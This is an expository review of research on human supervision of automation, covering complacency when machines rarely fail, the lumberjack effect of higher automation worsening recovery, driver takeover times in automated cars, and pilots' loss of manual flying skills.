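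*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people often miss rare targets because they are not thinking about the search, whereas most of the research on these misses assumes that people search too briefly or judge too strictly. Sixty people each searched 1,420 displays online for a letter T among Ls. A T appeared in 10 per cent of the displays for some people and 50 per cent for others. On a quarter of the searches, the program then asked whether they had just been thinking about the task or something else. People were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the prevalence effect.

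If that holds up, rarity causes the withdrawal of attention that a peak would require. But mind wandering cannot be the whole explanation, because people took longer to answer "absent" when their minds had wandered, while rarity made such answers quicker. The measure also relies on people's own reports, which a miss may influence. Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers slowed down after a miss although nobody had told them about it, which suggests that people often sense when they have missed something. They may then be more likely to say that their minds had wandered.

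## How people ration attention to a machine they trust

Most supervisors have other work to do, and any attention they give the machine has to come from that work. The psychologist Chris Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, describes a model of where operators look. It predicts the chance that someone looks at a particular display from four quantities:

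P(look) = salience − effort + expectancy + value

Salience is how strongly the display catches the eye, and effort is how far the eyes have to travel to reach it. Expectancy is how likely something is to happen there, and value is how much the task matters. When a machine becomes more reliable, expectancy falls even if the other three stay the same. A driver may think stopping at red lights is the most important thing the car does, yet no longer check that it does. Wickens notes that operators rarely look at out-of-the-way displays that seldom change, even when they value them.

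Supervisors judge a machine's reliability by the failures they notice, which depend on how much they check. Each stretch without a noticed failure raises their trust, so they check less and miss more of the failures that occur. The machine then looks more reliable than it is, and their trust rises again.

Suppose software makes ten errors a month and a reviewer checks half of its output. The reviewer finds about five errors and, without allowing for the unchecked half, concludes that the software makes five. If the reviewer then checks only a quarter, they will find two or three errors the next month, and the software will seem to have improved even though it hasn't changed.

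This loop continues only while missed failures stay hidden. Many do. For example, a driver who is looking elsewhere won't notice the car running a stop sign at an empty junction. A crash would correct the driver's trust, but only after causing harm.

People draw the same conclusion from a clean record when no machine is involved. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on accident investigations, describes a near miss in May 2015 between a train and a team of British track workers. The team had walked back along the line unharmed earlier that day while trains were running, so they assumed they could do it again after lunch.

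### The first failure

The longer a machine runs without failing, the less its supervisor expects a failure, so that expectation is lowest just before the first one. Suppose a supervisor starts by treating every possible failure rate as equally likely. After n uses without a failure, the supervisor should estimate the chance of failure on the next use as 1/(n + 2), which is one in ten after eight uses and one in 1,000 after 998. If the machine then fails, the estimate roughly doubles, so the supervisor has more reason to be alert for a second failure than for the first.

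Wickens argues that people handle the first failure particularly badly because it is totally unexpected. He cites the combined results of two experiments with 48 people with air traffic control experience. Software that advised them how to keep aircraft apart gave perfect advice for several blocks of trials, then recommended a manoeuvre that would send one aircraft into the path of another. Participants resolved fewer conflicts on that trial than when the advice was right.

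Half of the participants also had a display showing the aircraft's heights, and their performance fell much less at the first failure. This suggests that some of the others missed the error because they could not easily see it, so misplaced trust explains only part of the decline. Wickens reports only the first failure, so the results do not show how much better people would have handled a second.

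Because of the first-failure effect, average miss rates from experiments with many failures probably understate how often people miss a rare failure in a real system. If a machine fails ten times during an experiment, participants who notice the first failure know during the other nine that the machine can fail. A pilot or driver may encounter a particular kind of failure only once in a lifetime.

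### Constant and changing reliability

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported what they called the first empirical evidence that complacency harms performance. In two experiments, forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They did a tracking task by hand and managed the aircraft's fuel, while an automatic routine monitored the system for malfunctions. They had to catch any malfunction the routine missed.

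Parasuraman and colleagues defined reliability as the percentage of malfunctions that the routine detected. It stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and alternated between the two levels every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those whose routine had changing reliability.

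This experiment found a difference between constant and changing reliability, though researchers often cite it as evidence that high reliability makes people complacent. The alternating routine was about as reliable on average as the two constant routines taken together, so if only the average level mattered, participants in the alternating and constant conditions should have detected about the same share of failures.

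In real systems, however, highly reliable automation also tends to be consistent. A supervisor has an obvious reason to keep watching a routine that catches half of all malfunctions in one ten-minute period and nearly all in the next. A routine whose catch rate varies between 99 and 99.9 per cent still looks perfect in almost every such period.

In another 1993 study, May and colleagues tested different levels of reliability. People detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, which supports the claim that supervision gets worse as reliability rises. But even with low reliability, they detected a smaller share than people who monitored without automation. The automation catches some malfunctions itself, so this does not mean that more went unnoticed overall.

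When Parasuraman and colleagues' participants only had to monitor the automation, they detected its failures very efficiently, and changes in its reliability made no difference. Competition between tasks therefore seems to have caused their earlier misses. This differs from the vigilance decrement, which Mackworth found in people who had nothing to do but watch a clock. It also suggests that an employer could improve supervision by taking away supervisors' other tasks. But these sessions lasted half an hour, and a supervisor who only monitors for a whole shift may find something else to do.

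### Machines that almost never fail

The automation in that experiment failed often enough for Parasuraman and colleagues to compare detection over periods of minutes. In *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, Bailey and Scerbo (2007) studied reliability closer to that of real equipment. In two studies, participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays for failures. The researchers also tested whether people would detect a single automation failure over three sessions.

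Researchers found that automation with realistic reliability "severely impaired" people's ability to monitor it. As reliability rose, people trusted the system more and monitored it less well. Their monitoring also worsened as they gained experience with the system, and was worst when the monitoring itself was mentally demanding.

An earlier dissertation by Bailey (2004), *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, describes two studies with a similar design. People who reported greater trust and confidence in automation, and more frequent use of it, monitored less well.

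These results fit the trust loop, but they do not show that trust causes people to check less. Someone who rarely checks will see few failures and may trust the machine more as a result. Reliability might also affect trust and monitoring separately. An experimenter could distinguish between these explanations by giving two groups the same machine and telling only one group that it is excellent.

Singh, Tiwari and Singh ran a larger test with 120 non-pilots. Participants trained with the automation for 30 or 60 minutes, then had to detect its malfunctions in a flight simulation under one of three reliability conditions. High, constant reliability increased complacency. This result and those of Bailey and Scerbo together make it harder to attribute the whole effect to constant reliability.

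Simple learning may be enough to produce these results, without any carelessness by the operator. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) simulates the operator using networks of simple units that learn from experience. The model accounts for the basic complacency effect, the difference between constant and changing reliability, and the effects of task complexity and of returning control to the operator from time to time. But a model can fit known results for the wrong reasons, so people may be doing something more complicated.

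### How much checking is enough?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 to calling such operators complacent. In a passage that Aerossurance quotes, they argue that the word blames operators for missing signals when this may be "the fault of poor systems design". They also argue that operators with several tasks should check a reliable machine less often than an unreliable one. An investigator can therefore call someone complacent only after working out how often that person should have checked.

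A missed failure doesn't prove that the operator was checking too rarely. Suppose a gauge shows a fault for ten seconds before returning to normal, and an operator glances at it once a minute. The operator will catch about one fault in six. If faults are rare and the operator's other tasks are urgent, once a minute may still be the best possible schedule.

Much of the experimental work does not meet this standard. Singh and colleagues define complacency as an inability to detect an automation malfunction, which makes even an operator on the best possible schedule complacent. Investigators also use the word loosely. Aerossurance reports that a classification of British track-worker accidents and incidents since 2005 listed complacency and over-familiarity as a factor in 75 per cent of them, more than any other factor. It warns that the term may have served as a convenient label.

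*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tries to supply the missing standard. It assigns penalties to different ways of dividing attention in a flight simulation where a machine does one of the tasks, then calculates which way has the lowest penalty. In data from earlier experiments, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than others by this measure, but they became more efficient over time. The paper argues that this improvement is inconsistent with complacency, presumably because growing trust should have made their monitoring worse.

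The same paper is also a problem for Moray and Inagaki's argument, because its best checking schedule does not depend on how reliable the automation is. If that is right, reliability alone does not justify checking less. Other assumptions about costs give a different answer, so whether an operator counts as complacent can depend on which model the investigator chooses.

The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that complacency and automation bias overlap, and that attention plays a central part in both. It also reports that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that "simple practice" cannot overcome it.

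This answers the complaint about blame, since a person can divide attention badly without being lazy, but it does not show how much checking would have been right. The finding about practice also fits both views, because operators who already divide their attention as well as possible have no reason to change.

Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety consultant whose 2012 paper Aerossurance discusses, would drop the word "complacency". She distinguishes people who do not perceive a risk from people who perceive it and accept it. Accurate information about how often a machine fails may help people who underestimate the risk, but it won't change the behaviour of those who already know the failure rate and think more checking is not worth the effort.

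### A supervisor who weighs the cost of attention

Even a supervisor who knows the exact failure rate and makes no mistakes can produce a peak in uncaught failures. Let e be the share of failures that the supervisor catches, with f the failure rate as before. Catching them takes effort, which costs the supervisor ae²/2, where a sets how expensive attention is. Under this formula, each further improvement in e costs more than the last. Each missed failure costs the supervisor L. The supervisor's total expected cost is

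C = ae²/2 + fL(1 − e)

A small increase in e adds ae per unit to the cost of effort and saves fL per unit in missed failures. The supervisor does best where these are equal, at e = fL/a, capped at 1. When e is below 1, uncaught failures are f(1 − fL/a). The following results use a = L = 1.

| Failure rate (f) | Share caught (e) | Uncaught failures | Supervisor's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 0.500 |
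| 0.75 | 75% | 0.188 | 0.469 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.250 | 0.375 |
| 0.25 | 25% | 0.188 | 0.219 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.090 | 0.095 |

As the machine improves, uncaught failures first rise from zero to a peak of 0.25, because the supervisor's miss rate rises faster than the machine's failure rate falls, and then they decline. The supervisor is better off with each improvement, even while uncaught failures are rising, because the effort saved matters more to the supervisor than the extra misses.

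Bystanders do not share that saving. Suppose each uncaught failure also does harm B to a bystander, as when a car injures a pedestrian. Cutting the failure rate from 1 to 0.5 saves the supervisor 0.125 but increases the harm to bystanders by 0.25B. The improvement therefore does more harm than good if a failure hurts the bystander more than half as much as it hurts the supervisor (B > 0.5).

If the supervisor had to bear both costs, improving the machine could not raise the total cost. The supervisor could keep checking as before, with the same effort and fewer missed failures, and would check less only if that lowered the total further. With B = 1, for example, the supervisor would still catch every failure at f = 0.5, and the total cost would stay at 0.5.

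The peak depends on the assumptions about effort. In the model, a supervisor who tries hard enough can catch every failure, which is unrealistic. If a supervisor making full effort can catch at most 90 per cent of failures, the peak is only local, as on the steep curve with a floor.

The peak disappears if each extra minute of checking removes the same proportion of the remaining errors. Catching the last few errors then takes a lot of time, and uncaught failures stay constant as the machine improves, until checking is no longer worthwhile, as with Lijo's reviewer. The model therefore shows that a peak can arise from rational choice, but not that it does in practice. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua has since tested this with recruiters.

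Misplaced trust makes the result worse. The supervisor in the table knows the true failure rate, but one who counts only the failures they notice will estimate it as f × e. At f = 0.5, a supervisor who starts by catching everything estimates the rate correctly and reduces e to 50 per cent. They then notice failures at a rate of only 0.25, so they reduce e to 25 per cent, and so on towards zero. Uncaught failures rise from 0.25 towards 0.5. At f = 1, the supervisor keeps catching everything, because full checking remains worthwhile and reveals every failure. If the machine improves even slightly, to f = 0.9, the supervisor begins to check less and eventually misses nearly all of the failures.

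A supervisor could prevent the decline in supervision by estimating the total number of failures, which is the number found divided by the share that checking catches. For example, a reviewer who checks a random half of the documents and finds all five errors in them can estimate that there were ten in all. A driver who glances at the road now and then cannot make this estimate, because the driver does not know what share of the car's mistakes those glances catch.

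## More automation and worse recovery: the lumberjack effect

The more of a task a machine takes over, the worse its supervisor may cope when it fails. For example, two cars may use the same camera system to detect stop signs, but one only chimes while the other brakes by itself. When the camera misses a sign, the driver of the second car may be slower to step in, because the car has long handled stopping at signs.

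A higher degree of automation improves performance while the automation works and worsens it when the automation fails. Wickens and others call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder.

### Stages and levels

To test the claim, researchers need a way to say that one system automates more than another. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed the usual scheme in 2000. It divides a task into four stages, which in a hospital might look like this:

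1. Acquiring information: a monitor alerts a nurse to abnormal symptoms.
2. Analysing it: software combines the symptoms into a diagnosis.
3. Choosing an action: software recommends a treatment.
4. Carrying it out: an infusion pump delivers the drug.

Within each stage, the machine can do more or less of the work. At the third stage, software with a low level of automation offers the doctor several treatments to choose from. At a higher level, it picks one and goes ahead unless the doctor vetoes it, and at the highest level it decides alone. The levels at different stages are largely independent, so a hospital can fully automate diagnosis and still let the doctor choose the treatment.

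The degree of automation combines stages and levels into one ranking. Other things being equal, a system ranks higher if it works at a higher level within the same stage or extends to a later stage. Some systems can't be ranked against each other, such as software that makes a diagnosis alone and software that only suggests possible diagnoses but also suggests treatments. The ranking gives only an order, so a system at the third degree does not necessarily automate three times as much as one at the first.

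### Eighteen experiments

The main test of the lumberjack effect is a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch, Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey. It covers 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the original papers gave effect sizes, so Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions within each experiment, once by degree of automation and once by result. They treated two results as tied unless the difference was statistically significant.

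They then calculated Kendall's tau, which compares the two rankings pair by pair. It is 1 if the condition with more automation always has the higher result, −1 if it always has the lower one, and 0 if there is no trend. Suppose an experiment tests three degrees of automation, and people do significantly better with the highest than with the other two, which tie. Two of the three pairs fit the trend, and tau is 0.82 after correcting for the tie.

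Finally, they averaged tau across experiments. The table also counts how many experiments pointed each way.

| As the degree of automation rises | Experiments | Rises | No clear trend | Falls | Average tau | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 12 | 3 | 1 | 0.509 | 0.0005 |
| Performance after return to manual control | 9 | 1 | 3 | 5 | −0.337 | 0.031 |
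| Workload, as people report it | 12 | 2 | 4 | 6 | −0.242 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | 2 | 4 | 5 | −0.294 | 0.049 |

There is strong evidence that more automation improves routine performance, which is unsurprising because few people would install automation that made routine work worse. The evidence that it worsens recovery, which is what matters for supervision, comes from nine experiments with conflicting results. Five have negative taus, ranging from −0.33 to −1. Three have taus at or close to zero, and one has a tau of 0.33, meaning that people recovered better with more automation. Without the experiment with a tau of −1, the average shrinks to −0.25 and is no longer significant.

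The tests were also one-tailed, meaning they could detect an effect only in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would double the p-value for return to manual control to about 0.06. The p-value for workload appears to be a mistake, because the t statistic printed with it (−1.284, from 12 experiments) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.11.

Ranks don't show the size of an effect. An experiment with two conditions scores −1 whether the second group recovered a little worse or much worse, as long as the difference was statistically significant. A small experiment that misses a real effect scores 0. One of the zeros comes from a study by Metzger and Parasuraman of 20 air traffic controllers, who tended to do better by hand than with an unreliable aid, but the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.14). The averages also give every experiment equal weight, however many people took part. So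 the meta-analysis supports the view that recovery tends to get worse with more automation, but it doesn't show how much worse.

"Return to manual control" here covers only cases where the automation broke down completely and people had to do the whole task by hand. It measures how well they worked afterwards, not whether they would have noticed a subtler failure. Onnasch and colleagues' measure of situation awareness included direct tests of what people knew, as well as failures they overlooked and wrong advice they followed. A fall in that measure could therefore mean that people knew less about the situation, made more errors, or both.

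Situation awareness fell most sharply in an experiment by Li, Wickens and colleagues, in which people controlled a simulated robotic arm. The same experiment showed the largest gain in routine performance and the largest drop in workload. This fits the idea that the same change produces both the gain in performance and the loss of awareness, because a person with less to do has less reason to follow what is going on.

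What people do with the spare capacity also matters. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a separate meta-analysis, compares a system that controls only speed and following distance with one that also steers. With either system, drivers who took up other tasks had worse situation awareness than drivers without automation. But only the system that also steers gave drivers much opportunity to do this, because drivers with cruise control still had to attend to the road.

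### The step from advice to action

Onnasch and colleagues looked for conditions that made the effect stronger. They found no difference based on how many tasks people had to do at once, their expertise, or the design of the display. The result for the number of tasks is unexpected, because Parasuraman's participants caught failures easily when they had nothing else to do. The analysis included so few experiments that it could easily have missed a real difference.

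They did find a difference between automation that helps people understand a situation (the second stage) and automation that helps them decide what to do (the third). In the six experiments that compared systems on either side of this boundary, the average tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for return to manual control.

The second figure is much weaker than it looks. Only two of the six experiments measured return to manual control, with taus of −0.82 and −1, and Manzey, Onnasch and Reichenbach ran both. Onnasch and colleagues also found the boundary by searching results they already had, so it needs to be tested on new data before anyone relies on it.

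Such a boundary could plausibly come from the generation effect, which is people's tendency to remember material better when they have produced it themselves. An operator who chooses each action has to think about the state of the system and will have that knowledge when the automation stops, while one who only approves the machine's choices can do so without it.

*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) describes an experiment with a similar division of work. In one condition, a computer located and identified targets while the pilot controlled weapon release. Pilots responded faster to a monitoring task in that condition than under full automation. This result supports leaving the final action to a person, but it concerns attention while the automation was working, not recovery after a failure.

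Earlier researchers had concluded that a medium level of automation is best because it reduces work while keeping the person involved. Onnasch and colleagues rejected this as a general rule, arguing that every increase in automation seems to make recovery somewhat worse. Their ranked data cannot establish that either. Tau would be negative whether recovery got slightly worse at every step or held steady up to a certain point and then collapsed. The difference matters because in the second case a designer could increase automation up to that point without making recovery worse.

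### The nuclear control room

Most participants in the 18 experiments were students, and only three experiments used experts. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), who had long doubted the effect, tested it on professional operators in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a nuclear plant's control room, in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. Their 2018 paper, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, lists automation experiments going back to 1997 at the Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme based in Norway. In another early paper, they argued that complex systems are fundamentally different from simple ones, so researchers cannot deduce how people will perform in complex systems from experiments on simple tasks.

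Eight crews worked through operating procedures with the help of software. The software had four settings, from manual operation to a high degree of automation, and each crew used all four. Each session had three phases:

1. The crew spent about half an hour testing the system that relieves excess pressure. One of 16 pilot valves failed and left a relief valve stuck open. The crew was supposed to close a second valve, the block valve, to stop the flow.
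2. A new problem arose, such as a leak or an electrical failure, which brought the pressure relief system into use. The crew now had to close the block valve quickly to avoid losing coolant.
3. The reactor shut down automatically, which exposed the stuck valve again.

The degree of automation did not significantly affect how quickly or how well the crews responded. Their situation awareness, as Jamieson and Skraaning measured it, improved with more automation (p = 0.01). The researchers concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

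Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), raised five objections:

- The valve failed, but the software that was supposed to help the crew did not.
- The measure of situation awareness was unsuitable.
- The operators themselves reported feeling more out of touch at higher degrees of automation, and Jamieson and Skraaning gave this too little weight.
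- Eight crews may have been too few to detect an effect.
- The study did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off.

The first objection is the most serious. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the software stops working or gives bad advice, whereas software that works correctly may well help a crew manage a broken valve, and more of it may help more. The nuclear study partly tests the effect, because the stuck valve prevented the software from going on to the next step. But the crews never faced misleading software or the complete breakdown that the meta-analysis required.

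The last objection is weaker. A study that doesn't measure routine performance can't test the whole trade-off, but it can still test whether recovery gets worse, which is the only part in dispute.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) responded on sample size in *The Harder They Fall?* with a larger analysis that added data from two more scenarios. The effects on response time and task performance were still far from significant (p = 0.78 and 0.70). They put the power of this analysis at 94 per cent, meaning a 94 per cent chance of detecting an effect of some chosen size. The analysis could have missed a smaller effect, but it makes the original result hard to attribute to having only eight crews.

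The finding that situation awareness improved is weaker evidence against the lumberjack effect than the finding that performance did not change, because the measure of awareness is less convincing. After each session, operators rated how important various readings had been, and Jamieson and Skraaning compared these ratings with experts' ratings. Wickens and colleagues point out that an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. In a later defence, Skraaning and Jamieson explain that the questionnaire grew out of an eye-tracking measure, which had correlated with an established test of situation awareness in two studies. That supports the eye-tracking measure but does not show that the questionnaire measures the same thing.

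### What counts as a failure

Skraaning and Jamieson resumed the argument in 2024 with *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, published in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* and followed by fifteen commentaries and the pair's reply. They argued that researchers had defined automation failure too narrowly. In most experiments, a single automatic function stops working or gives a wrong answer for no apparent reason. In industry, software may do exactly what its designers intended but act on a faulty sensor, or two automatic systems may work against each other.

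The stuck valve might still count as an automation failure under a broad definition. Slides published in 2021 by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, list a stuck hydraulic valve as an example of one. Mica Endsley, who did much of the early research on situation awareness, wrote a largely hostile commentary on the nuclear study but accepted that the failure it used was representative of many real ones.

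If the stuck valve counts as a failure under the broad definition, the nuclear study is relevant evidence about one important kind of failure. But the nine experiments on return to manual control tested a different kind, so finding no effect with the valve does not contradict them.

The commentaries support the complaint about narrow experiments. Kanaan and Donmez reviewed 164 studies of automation in road and other surface transport and found only two that used failures arising from the wider system, such as a misleading sensor, according to Skraaning and Jamieson. In the fifteen commentaries, no one defended the usual kinds of failure as realistic.

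Endsley also objected that crews who had already dealt with one stuck valve would hardly be surprised by the next. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that they had randomised the order of the conditions, and that many crews still took a long time to find the solution or never found it. Randomising the order prevents practice from favouring one degree of automation over another, but it does not make the later failures unexpected. If the lumberjack effect is strongest at the first failure, averaging over four sessions would dilute it.

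The underlying disagreement is about whether the effect is universal. Skraaning and Jamieson treat it as a universal prediction, which a few good studies without an effect can refute. Endsley takes it to mean that more automation makes trouble more likely without always causing it. The universal version was already doubtful before the nuclear study, since four of the nine experiments in the meta-analysis did not show worse recovery. The weaker version has not been refuted, but it is of very little use to the designer of a particular control room unless someone can say which conditions produce the effect.

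The nuclear study shows that the lumberjack effect may not occur in one such setting, with trained crews, written procedures and software that gave accurate information. It does not show that these operators could do without the software as easily after relying on it for a long time. Their ratings suggest that they had doubts, though Skraaning and Jamieson note that unfamiliar software or a dislike of automation could explain the ratings.

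### More automation is not the same as fewer failures

The experiments behind the lumberjack effect vary the degree of automation, not the failure rate, so they don't test whether reliable automation is dangerous, though the effect is often quoted as evidence that it is. If people with more automation are slower to recover, a higher degree of automation raises m(f) at every failure rate. The experiments don't measure how steeply m(f) rises as failures become rarer, and whether uncaught failures peak depends on that steepness.

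Taken by itself, the effect even favours combining high reliability with a high degree of automation. Suppose that, compared with a simpler system, a more automated one saves an amount g each time it works and costs an extra amount c each time it fails. If it fails on a share f of occasions, it is better on average when

g(1 − f) > cf, or f < g/(g + c)

A more automated system may still be worth having even if its failures are worse, provided they are rare enough. If a failure does 99 times as much harm as a success does good, the system is worth having once it fails less than 1 per cent of the time.

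This holds only if c stays constant as the machine improves. But c may grow, since supervisors tend to check less after a long run without failures. It would have to grow by a larger factor than the failure rate shrinks to outweigh the benefit of better reliability.

An experiment could measure this by assigning each person one of two degrees of automation and one of several failure rates, then comparing how much harm gets through in each combination. Comparing an old product with its replacement often can't separate the effects of reliability and degree of automation, because both have increased.

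## Taking back control, and losing the skill to do it

A supervisor who notices a failure still has to correct it in time, so a late or clumsy correction raises the miss rate just as inattention does. The supervisor has to take over the machine's task in the seconds after a failure, and may have forgotten how to do it after months or years without practice.

### Six steps in a few seconds

Suppose a car is steering itself along a motorway while its driver types a message on a phone. The car follows the wrong lane marking and heads for a barrier. The driver has to:

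1. notice that something is wrong, from a warning or from the car's movement
2. look up at the road
3. understand where the car is heading and where the other traffic is
4. decide whether to steer, brake or do both
5. act, which means first putting down the phone and getting both hands back to the wheel
6. stabilise the car on a safe course.

These steps can overlap or happen in the wrong order. In the driving simulator study *How Does Approaching a Lead Vehicle and Monitoring Request Affect Drivers’ Takeover*, 18 to 26 per cent of participants took control before looking back at the road. Fewer than 3 per cent did so when the car had prompted them beforehand to watch the road.

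Researchers usually measure takeover time, which runs from the warning or hazard to the driver's first deliberate input, such as turning the wheel by more than two degrees. This excludes the time the driver then needs to get the car under control. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, drivers took an average of 3.1 seconds to press the button that gave them control, then another 3.9 seconds on average, and up to 21, to get the car under control. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites a study in which some drivers could brake but do nothing else to avoid a collision.

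### Time needed and time available

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, nearly all of them in simulators. The average takeover times in 520 experimental conditions had a mean of 2.72 seconds. The standard deviation between these condition averages was 1.45 seconds. They ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

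Holding a phone or another device added 1.33 seconds to takeover time, while a visual task that left the hands free, such as watching a film on a fixed screen, added 0.29 seconds. In *Overall Effects of Non-Driving Related Activities’ Characteristics on Takeover Performance*, Shi and Bengler also found that takeovers were slower after activities that occupied the hands or blocked the driver's view.

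A car at 120 kilometres an hour covers 33 metres every second. A driver who takes the average 2.72 seconds to take over travels 91 metres before braking, and one who takes 1.33 seconds longer because of a phone travels 135 metres. If both then brake hard, at 8 metres per second squared, each needs another 69 metres to stop. The second driver is still travelling at about 96 kilometres an hour at the point where the first stops.

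Slow drivers matter more than average ones. In the studies that gave both figures, Zhang and colleagues found that the mean response time was about 12 per cent above the median, because a few people took much longer. If individual times follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, that gap implies that one driver in a hundred needs more than 7.4 seconds and travels nearly 250 metres before responding.

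Even this is probably too optimistic for a very reliable car. The averages exclude participants who never responded. Drivers were also about a second faster at their second takeover than at their first, and in a car that almost never fails, nearly every takeover is the driver's first. Zhang and colleagues warn that their results cannot be used to estimate crash risk, which depends on extreme cases such as a driver who has fallen asleep.

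A long takeover time can be harmless, though. Drivers with more time available took 1.35 seconds longer, presumably because they used it to check their mirrors or adjust their seat. In their review of 100 articles, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) cite 1,143 takeovers in real cars that averaged only 1.14 seconds. They conclude that more time helps only up to a point, since a driver may mistake a very early warning for a false alarm.

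How much warning a driver gets before having to take over depends on the car, and a Level 2 car may give none. Earlier reviewers judged that a fully distracted driver needs at least 7 seconds, and that 10 is adequate. When *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two real cars in situations they could not handle, the warnings came about half a second before the cars left their lane.

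Pilots usually have longer to take back control. An airliner descending normally at 700 feet a minute is still 43 seconds from the ground at 500 feet, and one falling from 35,000 feet at 10,000 feet a minute has three and a half minutes. But pilots can use up much of that time before they notice a problem. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on failure detection, describes a 1968 simulator study of pilots on final approach. Without a caution light, they took 16 seconds on average to notice that the autopilot had silently stopped controlling the aircraft, and 7 seconds to notice that it was making the aircraft drift. In a 1997 study, pilots responded to a sudden roll within 5 seconds, but took between 13 seconds and more than four minutes to respond to an instrument that was slowly going wrong.

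Bainbridge thought manual shutdown was acceptable in slow industrial processes, where an operator may have several minutes to work out what is happening. For failures that develop within seconds, as in some nuclear reactors, she thought only a reliable automatic response would do. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant. A faster alarm would therefore help a distracted driver more than the operator of a slow plant, whose main difficulty is likely to be understanding the fault.

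### Controlling and watching

Supervisors also start at a disadvantage because they are not controlling the machine themselves. Gawron summarises a series of experiments on this that Kessel and Wickens began in 1978. People either used a joystick to follow a moving target or watched an automatic system do it. They pressed a trigger when they noticed a sudden change in how the system responded to commands, and they noticed these changes faster and more accurately when they were in control.

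A person in control knows what command they just gave and what should happen next, so a wrong response is easy to notice. People did no worse with a joystick that offered no resistance, although Kessel and Wickens had thought that the feel of the joystick might also help. In later experiments, mental arithmetic made watchers worse at detecting failures, while an extra tracking task made controllers worse. This suggests that the two groups relied on different cues.

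Ephrath and Curry had found the opposite in 1977. They asked 15 professional pilots to land a simulated aircraft in zero visibility, with the autopilot controlling all, some or none of its movement. The pilots were slower to detect failures in whatever they were controlling by hand, and those were the only failures they missed. In 1981 the engineer William Rouse suggested that both results could be right, because controlling a machine helps people detect faults if it gives them useful cues and leaves them enough attention to notice those cues. Landing in zero visibility probably leaves much less attention to spare than steering on a quiet motorway.

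If so, a motorway driver loses useful cues as soon as the car starts steering, however often it fails.

### Skills that fade without use

Loss of practice could help explain why the miss rate rises as failures become rarer. If drivers practice only when they have to take over, a driver whose car fails once a month practices twelve times a year, while one whose car fails once a decade gets no practice in most years. The driver's skill may also keep declining long after the car stops improving, so a test soon after an upgrade would understate the harm.

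Bainbridge distinguishes manual skill from knowledge of the process. An experienced operator changes a plant's output smoothly with a few well-timed actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing above and below the target. An operator who is out of practice may cause the same swings, and then cannot easily tell whether they come from a fault in the plant or from their own attempt to correct it.

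Knowledge fades because people recall most easily what they use often. Bainbridge compares unused knowledge to a school subject that someone passed an exam in and has not thought about since. She also thinks operators learn how a process behaves only by acting on it and seeing what happens, so they cannot learn this from classroom teaching alone.

Gawron describes an experiment from 2000 in which thirty maritime students diagnosed faults with the help of software. For some, the software made the diagnosis by itself, while others first had to enter readings from the affected systems. Both groups got the same advice, but students with the fully automatic version took more wrong actions. When the experimenters removed the software, the students who had entered readings approached the problem more systematically.

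Bainbridge also reported a concern that the operators of her day, who had once run their plants by hand, were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have. If the concern is justified, evidence from an automated system's first supervisors will make supervision look easier than it will be for their successors.

### Airline pilots flying by hand

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. Only two of them ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows the pilot how to steer) switched off. The 16 pilots still flew well with both off. During arrival, they strayed from their assigned height on 5 of 48 occasions, compared with 1 of 48 on autopilot, and overall the automation made no significant difference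 in this phase.

The pilots had more trouble with speed when only some of the automation was on. After breaking off a landing, they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds when they steered by hand but left the throttle automatic, compared with 2 of 32 when they did everything by hand.

The skills that required thought had declined more. All 16 pilots had learned to navigate by radio beacons, but none still practised without the flight computer. Fifteen could still tune in a beacon. However, seven misplaced the point at which they had to break off the landing, six did not fly the published heading afterwards, and only one completed the exercise without an error of this kind.

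Casner and colleagues then secretly disabled the system that alerts pilots to instrument failures and made instruments fail. Nearly every pilot noticed each failure, but many could not work out what was wrong. Only nine of the 16 diagnosed a faulty heading indicator, although the cockpit had other heading indicators that worked. In another test, all the airspeed readings became false. A similar failure preceded the crash of Air France 447 in 2009. Fifteen pilots followed the false readings until the stall warning went off, and half of the group set it off at least four times.

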